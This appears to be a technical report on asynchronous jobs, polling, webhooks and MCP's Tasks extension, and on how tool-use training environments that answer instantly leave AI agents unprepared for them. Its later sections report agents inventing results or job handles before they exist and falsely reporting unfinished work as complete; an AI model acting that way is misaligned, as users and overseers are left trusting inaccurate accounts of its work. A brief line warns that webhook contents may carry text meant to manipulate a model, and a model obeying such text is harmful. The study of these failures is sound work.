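# Asynchronous Jobs, Long-Running Operations and Eventual Consistency in Tool-Use Training Environments

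## Tool calls and the training environments that answer at once

An asynchronous operation is one that a service accepts now and finishes later. Much business software works this way. A payment provider, cloud platform or accounting system will often respond to a request within a second but do the work over the following minutes, and some of its pages may show old data for a while after a change. Developers train many AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by operating software) in artificial copies of business software. In several of the largest published collections of these copies, every request finishes before the response comes back. An agent that has never had to wait may assume that a response means the job is finished, trust out-of-date data, or order the same work twice.

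### The agent loop and the score

An agent starts from an instruction in plain language. The language model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. The harness, the software around the model, runs the call and adds the result to the model's prompt. The model reads the result and issues another call, repeating this until it writes a closing report. One complete attempt, from instruction to report, is called an episode.

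*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop, using τ for the transcript so far. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on τ. The harness appends the action to τ, the environment produces a reply, and the harness appends the reply. The notation has no symbol for elapsed time, so two replies look the same in τ whether they came a second or an hour apart, unless the text of a reply includes a timestamp. The model also can't see changes in the outside world between calls until it checks for them with another call.

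In reinforcement learning, a verifier scores each finished episode, and the training algorithm then makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more probable. The verifier may be a program, a second language model or both. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, present a system called Agent World Model and let the model they are training attempt each task 16 times. An attempt scores 1.0 if it completes the task, 0.1 if it partly completes it and 0 otherwise, except that a malformed call ends the attempt at once with a score of −1. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, weights each attempt by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. If four of the 16 attempts succeed and the other 12 score 0, the successes get a weight of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6.

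When all 16 attempts get the same score, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. So training strengthens a habit such as waiting or checking twice only if that habit changes the score in some episodes.

### Live services, imitated tools and generated code

This training needs a great many episodes, so the choice of tools depends largely on cost. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options into production, simulated and synthetic environments. Production environments are live services. They behave authentically, but they are expensive to scale and their network latency destabilizes training. The lay summary of *Agent World Model* adds that it is risky to let an unfinished agent make thousands of attempts on a banking website or a hospital's records. Live services do have one advantage here, since they already have real delays that developers would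 otherwise need to build in.

In a simulated environment, a language model reads each tool call and writes a plausible reply in place of a working tool. In an extreme case, Tang and colleagues use a single free model with 8 billion parameters to invent the tasks, play the user, write the tool results and grade the finished episodes. The tools are just names and parameter descriptions from a collection of web APIs, with no functions behind them. Tang and colleagues argue that reasonable and consistent replies are enough. An imitated weather service that reports light rain in Seattle on a dry day does little harm, because the agent still learns to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the fields that come back.

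That seems right for weather, but it is less convincing for work that takes time, where the agent has to learn how a reply relates to what has happened since. The imitating model works from the tool descriptions, the user's goal and the transcript. It could reply "still processing", but there is no job running and no clock to determine when the answer should change.

The compromise is generated code, where a language model writes the tools once, as programs that then run over stored data without its help. Xu and colleagues reserve the word "synthetic" for this arrangement. From here on, this report follows a wider usage, in which any made-up set of tools and data is a synthetic environment, including an imitated one.

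Researchers disagree about whether generated code or imitated tools train models better. Wang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model both ways, using GPT-5 to imitate the tools. They report scores on BFCLv3, a function-calling benchmark, of 65.9 with generated code and 52.5 with imitation. Tang and colleagues report that their imitated environments beat baselines including Agent World Model in most tests. The dispute is about consistency and expense, not delay.

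### How a generated endpoint answers

Wang and colleagues modelled their pipeline on how people build ordinary software. GPT-5 starts from 100 popular domain names and proposes 1,000 scenarios, such as a shop or a music service, then writes ten user tasks for each. It then designs database tables to support those tasks, fills them with sample rows, specifies the tools and writes their Python code. Finally, it writes checking code that compares the database before and after an episode. The pipeline runs each piece as soon as the model has written it and returns any error message to the model for correction. A typical environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and a hundred environments cost about $57.

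One product of this process is a simplified Spotify, parts of which Wang and colleagues print. An endpoint is a function that the agent can call as a tool, and the endpoint that creates a playlist comes down to the following, with the names changed and the details left out:

```python
async def new_playlist(request):
    db = open_database()
    row = Playlist(title=request.title)
    db.add(row)
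    db.commit()             # the write takes effect
    answer = describe(row)  # the reply comes from the same row
    db.close()
    return answer
```

The call to `db.commit()` makes the new row permanent, and the next line builds the reply from that row. The request does not go through a queue, and the function cannot return successfully before the commit. The endpoint that lists playlists opens the same database, so a read issued a moment later includes the new playlist.

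The example follows a general rule. Wang and colleagues instruct the generating model to commit every insertion, update and deletion within the endpoint and to close the database session before returning. They also forbid error handling of any kind. (Their instructions ask for "atomic" endpoints too, but mean by it only that each endpoint should do one thing.)

The instructions for sample data ask for variety in status fields and give "pending" and "completed" as examples, so a generated shop may well contain a pending order. But the printed code and prompts include no background process that would advance such an order, so it stays pending until the agent changes it. They also include no artificial latency or lagging reads. Timeouts appear only as failures. When a tool server reports one, the training software classes it as an environment error, ends the attempt and awards zero, so the model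 never practises responding to a timeout.

Some ambiguity is accidental. A language-model judge found at least one bug in 74 of 100 sampled environments, and about 4 percent of training attempts hit runtime errors. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, an error during a tool call misled the agent into creating a duplicate event and then adding a session to the wrong one. Delay causes very similar trouble in real services, but here the trouble came from a defect rather than an exercise designed to teach agents to handle it.

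Other developers can inherit these conventions. The package page for Snowflake's *agent world model* describes the pipeline for generating more environments, and Hugging Face's *Environments* catalogue offers the original thousand environments through OpenEnv, a training library.

EnvFactory produces the same behaviour in a different way. One agent searches the web for real API documentation, another writes the code and a third tests it; together they produced 85 environments with 842 tools. Each environment stores its data in the attributes of a Python object. Xu and colleagues tell the coding agent that tools must act on these attributes directly and must never simulate external APIs or network requests. They also forbid it to use the computer's clock. The current time is stored as a string, which tools read when they need the date. The printed instructions give no rule for advancing it,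 so an agent could make forty calls without the stored time changing.

The acceptance test makes delay even harder to introduce. After running the tools, the testing agent saves the state and compares it with the original state plus the expected changes. A tool that deliberately applied its change two minutes later would probably fail that comparison, and the coding agent would get it back as a bug.

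The most recent of these systems is Apple's SynthAPI. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 apps with a total of 10,472 functions. The functions can access data only through four fixed operations, which create, read, update or delete a record, and the environment logs every operation. Scoring delayed effects would require a hidden record of everything that happened, and this log comes close to that.

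SynthAPI's agent writes short Python programs that call these functions, and only such calls change the data, so a program that slept for two minutes would find the database unchanged. Szot and colleagues describe no queue, latency or stale reads. Their verifier runs only when the agent calls `complete_task`, which also ends the episode. If an email left the outbox a minute later, the score could not reflect it.

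### What immediate answers buy

The designers had good reasons for this. Szot and colleagues stress that their environment is deterministic, meaning that the starting database and the agent's actions determine everything that follows. A developer can therefore replay a failed episode and get the same failure. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues ban the real clock and ask for a fixed seed wherever a tool needs random numbers.

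Speed matters at least as much. Agent World Model runs 1,024 copies of its environments at every training step, each with its own database, and resets a copy by restoring the original data. Training lasts up to 96 steps, so if one tool in each batch took ten real minutes and training waited for the slowest episode, the delays would add up to 16 hours. Szot and colleagues trained 849 models and needed 1.8 million episodes just to evaluate them on two benchmarks. It is hard to imagine running that many episodes with real delays.

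Checking is simpler too. No work is still running when the last call returns, so one snapshot of the database holds everything the agent did. Wang and colleagues can therefore save the snapshots and score them while the next batch of episodes runs.

After training on SynthAPI's full data, a 9-billion-parameter model improved from 26.4 to 77.0 percent on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps. Szot and colleagues describe the benchmark as testing whether an agent can combine information from different apps while handling distractors and constraints. An agent needs these skills whether or not its tools are slow.

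Beyond the lack of practice, some scoring rules count an extra check against the agent. Xu and colleagues subtract a penalty for long sequences of calls and strip redundant calls from their reference solutions. Tang and colleagues add "no redundant trials" and efficiency to the marking criteria as training gets harder. These rules sensibly discourage dithering, but where the first read is always right, a second read is redundant by definition. Experiments are needed to show whether, and how strongly, the resulting habit of not rechecking carries over to live services.

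Memory is another case. During training, Agent World Model shows the model its instructions, the list of tools and only the three most recent turns. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.5 on BFCLv3 with this short window and 55.4 when training and testing both used the full history. But an identifier returned on the second turn would be gone from the prompt by the sixth, unless the agent had used it again. That matters little when every tool returns its finished result, but it could be a serious problem when the identifier is the only way to find out whether a job has ended.

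### Atomic tool calls and the four moments

The property that the playlist endpoint has, and many production tools lack, has a definition in Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. They describe a tool call by the action a that the agent dispatches, the response r that it receives, the true state of the world S before the dispatch and the true state S′ after it. A tool is atomic if and only if

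r ≡ (S → S′)

The response accurately reflects the change of state, so the agent can treat what it reads as what happened. Where this fails, Mansoor and colleagues distinguish the response channel, which is what the agent sees, from the effect channel, which is what happened on the server. They attribute the failure to timeouts, reads that lag behind writes, and compound operations that only partly complete.

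They present the definition as consistent with atomicity in databases, where a transaction either commits completely or leaves no partial effects. But a transaction can be atomic even when the tool call that started it is not. For example, a database may record a payment and the network may then lose the reply.

The definition also does not specify when S′ holds. Suppose a service returns "accepted, job 17". The response is faithful if S′ is the world an instant later, when job 17 is in the queue. But if S′ is the world in which the requested work exists, the response does not show that S′ has been reached. An agent that mistakes the first state for the second will wrongly conclude from an accurate response that the work is done.

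Four moments describe a request more clearly than the single arrow does. A request is *accepted* when the service takes responsibility for it, and it has *taken effect* when the requested change exists. The change is *visible to reads* when a given query would show it, and the outcome is *reported to the caller* when the agent is told of it. In the playlist endpoint, these moments are not strictly simultaneous, since the commit comes a few lines before the return, but the agent cannot act between them and so can treat them as one.

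In a small accounting task, an agent must export 40,000 invoices, email the download link to an accountant exactly once, and confirm that the email was sent. With tools like those of Agent World Model, three calls would be enough: the export returns the link, the email tool returns the sent message, and a search of sent mail finds that message.

The production version has the same three tools with different guarantees. The export returns a job handle, an identifier the agent can use later to check whether the work has finished. The email tool does not accept an idempotency key, a label that would let the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. A sent message does not appear in the sent-mail search until 120 seconds after it goes out.

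| Moment | Creating a playlist | Exporting the invoices | Emailing the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | During the call | When the service returns the job handle | When the mail service takes the message |
| Taken effect | During the call, at the commit | When the file is complete, some time later | When the message goes out |
| Visible to reads | From the commit onwards | When the job's status shows that it has finished | In the sent-mail search, 120 seconds after the message goes out |
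| Reported to the caller | When the call returns | When the agent next asks about the job | When the call returns, or never if the reply gets lost |

Suppose the call to send the email times out, and ten seconds later the agent searches the sent mail and finds nothing. The message may never have been sent, or it may have been sent but not yet appear in the search. Sending it again is correct if the first attempt failed, but if it succeeded and there is no idempotency key to catch the repeat, the accountant gets two emails. In environments like Agent World Model's, an empty search means the message wasn't sent, so an agent trained only in such environments has had no reason to doubt that result.

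## Job handles, polling and webhooks

The invoice export in the last example returns a job handle almost immediately and builds the file afterwards. The agent can poll the service, which means asking it repeatedly whether the file is ready. Alternatively, the service can send a webhook, which is a message to an address it was given beforehand, when the job ends. Both methods work well for ordinary programs. They work less well for a language model, because each poll adds text to its prompt and it can't receive a webhook between turns.

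### What the first reply means

Google's *Long-running operations*, a design rule for APIs also known as AIP-151, describes the basic pattern. A method that may take a significant time should return an object called an `Operation` in place of its usual response. Google's rule of thumb for "significant" is ten seconds. The `Operation` works like a promise in JavaScript or a future in Python, a token that stands in for a value that doesn't exist yet. For the invoice export, the first reply and a later one might look like this:

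```json
{ "name": "operations/export-17", "done": false }

{ "name": "operations/export-17", "done": true,
  "response": { "file": "invoices.csv", "rows": 40000 } }
```

The `name` is the job handle. When `done` becomes true, the object contains either the response the caller wanted or an error. Until then, it may include progress metadata. Google's interface also lets a client cancel an operation or wait for it with a time limit.

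Many web services mark the same moment with HTTP status code 202, "Accepted". Under the HTTP standard, a 202 means that the server has taken the request but has not finished processing it, and may never act on it. HTTP cannot send a second status code later, so the caller has to learn the outcome through another request or a separate message. All codes from 200 to 299 are classed as "successful", so a harness that sorts responses only into successes and errors will give the model a 202 as a success, and the model may not see any difference from a finished export.

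The two stages also produce different errors. AIP-151 requires an error that prevents the job from starting to be returned immediately, as with any other method. A request for invoices from February 31, for example, fails on the first call and returns no handle. But if the disk fills up at invoice 31,000, the first call has already succeeded and the error appears only in the operation, so an agent that never polls won't learn about it. Google also reports partial failures in the metadata, so an export could finish with forty unreadable invoices mentioned only in a field that the agent has no particular reason to check.

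AIP-151 also says that when a long-running operation creates something, it should appear in lists and lookups while it is still being built, with a state field showing that it isn't usable yet. A search can therefore find an export that isn't ready, so an agent that checks its work by looking for the new item also has to read its state. The sent-mail search in the last section had the opposite problem, since it could miss a message that existed.

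An agent that starts a second job while the first is still running could cancel its own work. Google allows services to queue or refuse the second job, and some may let a later update replace an earlier one, in which case the earlier update ends with the status `ABORTED`.

Thryv Labs' *Long-running operations* (2025), an adaptation of AIP-151, uses an empty object as the success result for operations such as deletions. An agent might easily take that to mean nothing happened.

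### Jobs in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. A server offers the tools and a client, which is part of the harness, calls them. For its first year, MCP had no standard job handle. Bansal and Chang (2025), in *Tasks*, a proposal numbered SEP-1686, pointed out that a client couldn't ask whether a call was still running, and that if the result went missing it had to run the tool again. Some developers had split each slow tool into separate tools for starting the job, checking it and fetching the result. But this left the polling to the model, which Bansal and Chang considered expensive and unreliable. (The next section covers the field reports.)

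MCP added an experimental version of their idea in November 2025. In July 2026 it moved the feature out of the core protocol and redesigned it as an official extension, which works only if both the client and the server declare support for it. MCP calls a job a "task", which is different from the task a user gives an agent.

In the extension, the client makes an ordinary tool call and the server chooses how to respond. It can return the finished result, or it can return a job with an identifier, a status, a lifetime and a suggested polling interval. The client then sends `tasks/get` requests with that identifier until the job has ended, and the last response includes the result. The status has five possible values:

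| Status | Meaning | What the status alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `working` | The job is in progress | How far it has got |
| `input_required` | The server needs an answer from the client | Whether an answer is already on its way |
| `completed` | The tool returned a result | Whether that result is an error |
| `failed` | A protocol error stopped the request, or the job outlived its allotted time | Whether any of the work took effect |
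| `cancelled` | The job ended early at the client's request | How much it did before it stopped |

A job that reaches `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled` never changes status again.

The most misleading of these is `completed`. When an MCP tool fails, it normally returns a result with the `isError` flag set to true. The extension's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, reserves `failed` for errors in JSON-RPC, the message format underneath MCP, and requires `completed` for any job that returned a result, flagged or not. One of its examples is a completed job whose result reads "Failed to process request: invalid input". If the export tool reports its full disk through `isError`, the job's status will still be `completed`, and an agent that checks only the status will tell the accountant that the file is ready.

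This convention has changed twice. Bansal and Chang's proposal used `completed` for flagged errors. The version released that November, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), switched to `failed`, and the extension switched back to `completed`. The current rule separates protocol faults from faults in the work itself, which helps people who write clients but is less useful to a model that treats `completed` as success or whose training data came from the 2025 version.

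### Handles that work, and handles that get lost

A server must not return a handle until a `tasks/get` request for it would succeed. If the server keeps its jobs in eventually consistent storage, where a read may miss a recent write for a while, it has to wait until the new record is readable. *Tasks Extension* (SEP-2663; Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the redesign, includes this rule because a client that polled too early would otherwise get a "not found" error and couldn't tell whether the server had dropped the job or hadn't recorded it yet. Chang and McCaffrey accept that the wait will slow down some distributed systems.

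The rule covers only the record of the job. The work may have barely begun, and the rule doesn't help a client that never receives the handle. Bansal and Chang wanted the client to choose the identifier, so that it could repeat a request after a timeout and the server would recognise the repeat, but in both released versions the server generates the identifier. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, a job may be running under an identifier the client has never seen.

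The experimental version had a `tasks/list` method that might have helped the client find the job. Chang and McCaffrey removed it because many servers can't reliably tell which jobs belong to which caller, so a list could expose one customer's jobs to another. Under the July release, a client that loses its response stream must send the request again as a new one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Resending an export request would probably waste some computing, but resending a payment request could cause a second payment. A later section covers that problem and the idempotency keys that can prevent it.

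A client can also lose a handle after receiving it, for example by crashing. The specification recommends that clients save their handles to durable storage. In the talk *MCP Tasks (async)*, Davis (2026), a technologist at the workflow company Temporal, argues that this should be a requirement, since a job that survives every crash is of little use to a client that has lost the handle. A model with a short context window, like Agent World Model's, can also lose a handle when it drops out of the window, although each poll repeats the handle and so keeps it in the prompt.

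Handles expire as well. Under Google's guidance, operations may expire some time after they finish, with 30 days as a rule of thumb. MCP counts a job's lifetime from its creation, and the examples in the specification use one minute and one hour. Once the lifetime ends, the server may mark the job as `failed` and delete it, even if the work is still running. A ten-minute export with a one-minute lifetime could expire before it finished. The agent would see `failed` or an error that the job doesn't exist, and couldn't tell from either whether the file exists. The server can also change the lifetime after its first reply, so the value in that reply may be out of date.

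### Questions and cancellations

Some jobs pause until they receive further input. Davis gives the example of an invoice-payment tool that checks an invoice against the company's records, waits for a person to approve it, checks the records again and then pays. The tool has seven internal states, three of which (validating, reconciling and paying) appear to the client as `working`. After the approval, the job goes from `input_required` back to `working`. The supplier hasn't been paid yet, but an agent that has just handled the only request for input might assume it has.

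In the extension, when a job needs input, the server lists the questions in its response to `tasks/get`, each with its own key. The client sends the answers in a `tasks/update` request. The server may acknowledge them before the job's status changes, so the next poll can show the same question again. Servers should ignore an answer to a question that is no longer open, so a repeated answer usually does little harm. It is more of a nuisance when a client doesn't keep track of the keys and asks its user to approve the same invoice twice.

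The experimental version handled questions less well. A client that saw `input_required` had to call `tasks/result`, which kept the connection open until the whole job finished. Chang and McCaffrey call this "a blocking trap", since handles were largely meant to avoid long connections.

Cancellation is a request that the server must acknowledge but need not carry out, so the job may stay `working` for some time and then end as `completed`. The Model Context Protocol's official overview, *Tasks*, lists the `cancelled` status with the remark "not always honored".

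In the 2025 version, the server had to mark the job as `cancelled` before it replied, and the job kept that status even if the work then ran to the end, so the client got a definite answer that could be wrong. With the extension, the client gets the answer later, but it is more likely to be correct because the server can report a finished job as finished.

One weakness of the newer arrangement is that a client may delete its record of a job as soon as it requests cancellation, without polling again. If the job was sending a thousand emails, the client will have no record of how many were sent.

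### Where the extension stands

The proposal index on the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) site lists SEP-2663 as final. An MCP working group is now responsible for stabilising the extension and moving it into the core protocol. The next protocol release is due on 30 March 2027, according to MCP's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

The official C# library, documented in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, implements the extension, but according to the overview, support currently varies between client applications. Messages from the experimental version don't work with the extension, so a developer who wants to support both has to implement each separately. Davis, speaking before the July release, thought client builders had good reasons to wait because the protocol was complicated and its design was still changing.

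### What polling costs

Suppose the export takes 600 seconds and each poll, call and response together, adds 200 tokens to the transcript. The examples in MCP's specification suggest polling every 5 seconds. At that rate the agent polls 600 / 5 = 120 times and adds 24,000 tokens, and every poll but the last shows only that the job is still `working`.

The model also rereads its transcript on every turn. After the *k*th poll, the prompt contains 200*k* tokens of polling, so over the whole wait the model processes

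200 × (1 + 2 + … + 120) = 1,452,000 tokens

of polling text. Caching usually makes repeated text cheaper, so the bill grows more slowly than this figure suggests, but the prompt still fills up with near-identical status messages.

A common remedy is to double the gap each time. Starting from one second, the agent polls at 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds and so on, with the *n*th poll at 2ⁿ − 1 seconds. The ninth poll comes at 511 seconds, too early, and the tenth at 1,023. The agent has spent only 2,000 tokens, but it notices the end 423 seconds late. Putting a ceiling on the gap recovers most of that time:

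| Schedule | Polls | Tokens added | Delay in noticing this job's end | Longest delay for a job of another length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 seconds | 120 | 24,000 | None | 5 seconds |
| Every 30 seconds | 20 | 4,000 | None | 30 seconds |
| Doubling from 1 second | 10 | 2,000 | 423 seconds | About as long as the job itself |
| Doubling from 1 second, with gaps of at most 60 seconds | 15 | 3,000 | 3 seconds | 60 seconds |

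An agent can time its polls better by using progress information than by following a fixed schedule. If a poll at 150 seconds shows that 10,000 of the 40,000 invoices have been written, and the export runs at a steady pace, the agent can wait another 450 seconds and finish with two polls in total.

All of these schedules assume that the agent can wait. A model can't pause by itself, and each call goes out as soon as the model has written it. If a turn takes two seconds, an agent with no way to wait will poll about 300 times during the export. A harness can offer a tool that sleeps for a given time, although Bansal and Chang object that the model can't do anything else while the tool is running.

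MCP's suggested interval is meant to protect the server from too many requests, so it doesn't solve the token problem. A server may limit clients that poll more often. Davis worries about the load even when every client polls at a reasonable rate, such as when a million clients each ask about their own job and most of the jobs haven't changed. She suggests a shared endpoint that lists changed jobs, so that clients fetch only those.

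When ordinary code does the polling, it adds nothing to the transcript. An MCP client can run the whole loop and show the model only the final result, an option that a later section weighs. A model that does its own polling has to learn to balance the tokens each poll uses against the delay in noticing that the job has finished. EnvFactory's penalty for long sequences of calls would encourage fewer polls, but without a clock that advances, nothing would discourage the model from waiting too long between them.

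### Webhooks

A webhook lets the client receive updates without polling. A developer registers an address with the service, and the service sends an HTTP request there when something happens. *Delivery Behavior*, from Smartcar, a company that provides access to data from connected cars, describes the standard form, in which every delivery is a POST request to an address the customer has configured. The receiver responds to confirm that the message arrived. If no confirmation comes, the sender typically tries again.

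Retrying leads to duplicates. Suppose the receiver records "export 17 finished" and its confirmation then gets lost. The sender can't distinguish this from a message that never arrived, so it sends the message again. It is in the same position as the agent whose email call timed out. Agility Credit's *Handle Deliveries* promises delivery "one or more times", tells customers to expect duplicates, and requires them to process messages so that a repeat is harmless. If each copy of "export 17 finished" prompted an agent to email the accountant, the accountant could get two emails even though the export ran once.

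Agility Credit doesn't guarantee the order of deliveries either. A `working` message might fail at first and succeed on a retry, after the `completed` message has arrived. A receiver that stores the latest arrival would then show a finished job as unfinished. With MCP's states, a job that has ended never changes status, so the receiver can discard any later message that contradicts the final status. A more general approach is to fetch the job's current status whenever a message arrives.

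Messages can also fail to arrive. At-least-once delivery holds only while the sender keeps retrying, so a receiver that stays offline longer than that misses the message. Subscriptions may lapse too. *Add Events design sketch proposal*, by MCP contributor pja-ant (2026), outlines an events feature with polling, push and webhook delivery, in which webhook subscriptions expire unless the client renews them.

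MCP's existing status notifications have a similar weakness. They travel over a connection that the client holds open, and the July release removed the mechanism for resending messages after that connection breaks. Under the 2025 version, clients were not supposed to rely on notifications. The current overview allows them to where the server supports notifications, which seems optimistic for a client on a poor connection. Each notification contains the job's full status, so one `tasks/get` request after reconnecting is enough to catch up. An occasional poll also guards against missed webhooks and adds few requests.

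MCP's maintainers want to rely less on polling. In their roadmap, they call it "expensive" and prioritize letting servers announce that work has finished. An events extension, SEP-3415, became final in the autumn of 2026, and MCP's list of supporting clients distinguishes the same three delivery modes that pja-ant sketched. The maintainers also acknowledge in the roadmap a risk that Tasks, subscriptions and progress notifications will become three separate ways to handle "the server isn't done yet", each with its own life cycle and cancellation method.

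None of these mechanisms delivers anything directly to the model. A language model runs only when the harness sends it a prompt. Between turns, it has no running process and no address where a service could send a message. Bansal and Chang's proposal therefore has the host application notify the model.

For the invoice export, a program must be listening at the registered address when the webhook message arrives. It must save the message, discard duplicates, and use the job handle to find the conversation that started the export. It then adds the update to that conversation's transcript and calls the model, which can go on to email the link. The program should treat the message's contents as untrusted, like any other tool result, since they may include text written to manipulate the model. Without such a program, the agent will do nothing until the user next writes to it, even if the webhook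 arrives on time.

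## Agents that go on, stop or report before a job has finished

The invoice export takes ten minutes, and for most of that time the agent has only a job handle. While it waits, the agent can make four kinds of mistakes, even if every status it reads is accurate.

| Error | In the invoice export | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Using a result that does not exist yet | The agent guesses the file's address from the job handle and emails it | The accountant gets a dead link |
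| Reporting accepted work as done | The agent takes the handle as a sign of success and tells the user that the export is complete | Nobody notices if the job later fails |
| Ending the turn while "waiting" | The agent promises to email the link when the file is ready, then stops | The job finishes, but no email goes out |
| Polling without limit | The agent asks for the status on every turn, even after the job has stalled | The prompt fills up, or the agent runs out of turns |

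The first two errors come from the agent's false belief that the outcome is known. The other two can happen even when the agent understands that the job is still running. Researchers have mostly measured these errors separately, often in experiments designed for other purposes.

### Using a result that does not exist yet

The most direct evidence comes from *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark in which function calls return their results late. Its 358 source tasks come from two older benchmarks, BFCLv3 and NESTFUL. Each task is a chain of calls in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as finding a file, reading it and making a copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the tasks, human annotators corrected them, and Shi and colleagues then combined them into 712 instances of two or three unrelated tasks each.

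The agent makes one call per turn. In the printed examples, the environment first returns a message that the function is still running, then returns the result after the agent's next turn. A good agent uses that turn to work on another task.

Shi and colleagues describe a failure in which the agent has to find the ticker symbol of a company called Alpha Tech, look up its share price and buy 20 shares. The agent requests the symbol and learns that the function is still running. On the next turn, it makes up the symbol "ATGL" and looks up the price for that. The correct symbol was "ALPH". They saw this kind of failure mainly in weaker models. Stronger models tended to switch to another task and come back once the result had arrived.

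They score each run at three levels. At the step level, they compare function names and arguments with a reference solution, using F1 scores, which penalize both missing and wrong items. A sub-task counts as correct only if its calls and its final hidden data both match the reference. At the task level, every sub-task in the instance has to be correct. GPT-4.1 did best of 19 models, with these results:

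| Level | GPT-4.1's score |
|---|---|
| Function names (F1) | 96.22 |
| Arguments (F1) | 84.08 |
| Sub-tasks correct | 67.14 |
| Whole instances correct (overall score) | 38.06 |

The overall score doesn't show how often agents acted too early. The comparison accepts extra calls as long as the agent also makes the reference calls, so an agent could look up "ATGL", later look up "ALPH" and still pass. A premature call makes the run fail only if it changes the hidden data or misleads the agent. Shi and colleagues give examples of invented arguments but don't report how many there were.

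All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake. Newer agents still make it. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on tasks where a main agent hands out work to subagents and carries on while they run. A subagent's report is much like the result of a slow job, since it arrives later and the main agent may need it for the next step. In one task, the agents had to recover records from an encrypted database log. Two of them succeeded when all the reports arrived together. When the reports arrived one at a time, the same two opened the database before the first report arrived, then made up records from assumptions instead of decoding the log.

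Agents can invent job handles as well as results. In SEP-1686, their proposal for job handles in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Bansal and Chang describe a team at Amazon that split a code-migration tool into one tool for creating a job and another for fetching it. The model made up job names unless it listed the jobs first. In the invoice export, a wrong handle would probably produce a "not found" error, but it could also match last month's export, which is complete. Listing the jobs first is a reasonable precaution, but MCP's current extension has no method for it, so the tool would have to provide its own.

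### Reporting accepted work as done

AsyncTool doesn't penalize an agent for reporting success before a job has finished. In a run that Shi and colleagues present as correct behaviour, the agent places an order for 20 shares, and the environment returns a message that the function is still running. On the next turn, the agent declares everything completed, although no confirmation has arrived and, on a live exchange, the order could still have failed. The verifier accepts the run because it compares the calls and their effects with the reference.

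*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that run shell commands, calls the belief behind this error the *return assumption*. Under this assumption, every tool call returns within a limited time, and the requested action is finished when it does. The export tool does return within a limited time, but the export isn't finished by then.

Shell commands also often fail to finish within the call that started them. Yang and colleagues examined public runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In runs with harnesses that connect to commands through simple pipes, 8.5 percent of attempts included a call that the harness cut off, moved to the background or left running. The figure was 56.1 percent with harnesses that type into a shared terminal session.

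Their main experiments concern commands that ask a question when nobody is there to answer, such as a request to confirm a deletion. Most of the harnesses they tested close the command's input, so the command falls back on a default. Of 156 such commands, 18 then skipped the requested action and still returned status 0, the usual sign of success. In 225 runs of tasks that depended on such a question, five models falsely claimed success 34 times. Receipt, a tool that keeps the input open and reports to the agent what a stalled process is waiting for, reduced the false claims to 9 and raised genuine successes from 153 to 176. When the tool interrupted the process without giving the reason, the models made 20 false claims.

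In those runs the action had usually not happened and never would, so they show that agents trust a clean return, but not how agents treat a job that will finish later. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) comes closer to that situation. It uses scripted two-step tasks, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. After the first step succeeded, the model had to tag the task's stage. The correct tag meant that something had changed but work remained. Across nine models, 6.2 percent of responses claimed that the task was complete.

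The researchers then removed the tool for the second step and added a field stating that another system would handle it. The models still had no notice of the change, but false claims of completion rose to 64.4 percent. This was partly because the models reported more often, with the share of responses containing tags rising from 30.7 to 75.8 percent, and partly because the share of tags claiming completion rose from about a fifth to 85 percent.

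An accepted export puts an agent in much the same position, since another system has taken over and the agent has nothing to do for now. But the experiment changed two things at once, and Wang, Wang and Wu point out that a model may have used "completed" to mean that nothing remained for *it* to do. The four permitted tags didn't include one for work that the agent had handed over, so some of the false claims may reflect the lack of a suitable tag. An environment could fix this by letting the agent report a job as pending. (A later section covers how to score such reports.) When the researchers repeated the question for a separate sample of 820 false claims, the models gave the same answer every time.

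Newer models may make the opposite mistake and report too little progress. Wang, Wang and Wu also added the tags to τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. While work was under way, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage at only 5.8 to 11.5 percent of checkpoints, mostly because they named an earlier one. GPT-6 Astra was right at every such checkpoint, once the researchers had stripped the formatting around its tags, but at only 48.1 percent of checkpoints after the task was complete. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had a similar weakness. An agent with this habit would be less likely to announce the export too soon, but it might keep checking a file that was already finished.

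### Ending the turn while "waiting"

SEP-1686 describes a real case of this error. A research tool took a long time to produce reports, so its developers split it into one tool that started a report and another that fetched it. Sometimes the agent called the second tool once, said it was "waiting" and ended its turn, so it couldn't continue until the user sent another message. This also made it unclear how long the server should keep the result. Bansal and Chang, writing in October 2025, don't name the models involved or say how often this happened, but a more capable model would get stuck in the same way.

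Whether ending the turn is a mistake depends on the harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes two ways to handle background work. The harness can hold the turn open, though the user may then see "working" for an hour without knowing why, or it can end the turn and start a new one when it is notified that the work has finished. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a version of the second approach. The harness sends the model an interim reply with a job ID and a note that the work is still running and the result will come later. When the job ends, a signal can wake the agent.

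An agent can keep a promise to email the link only if it has a harness like that. The model can't determine whether it has one unless the harness or the developer provides that information.

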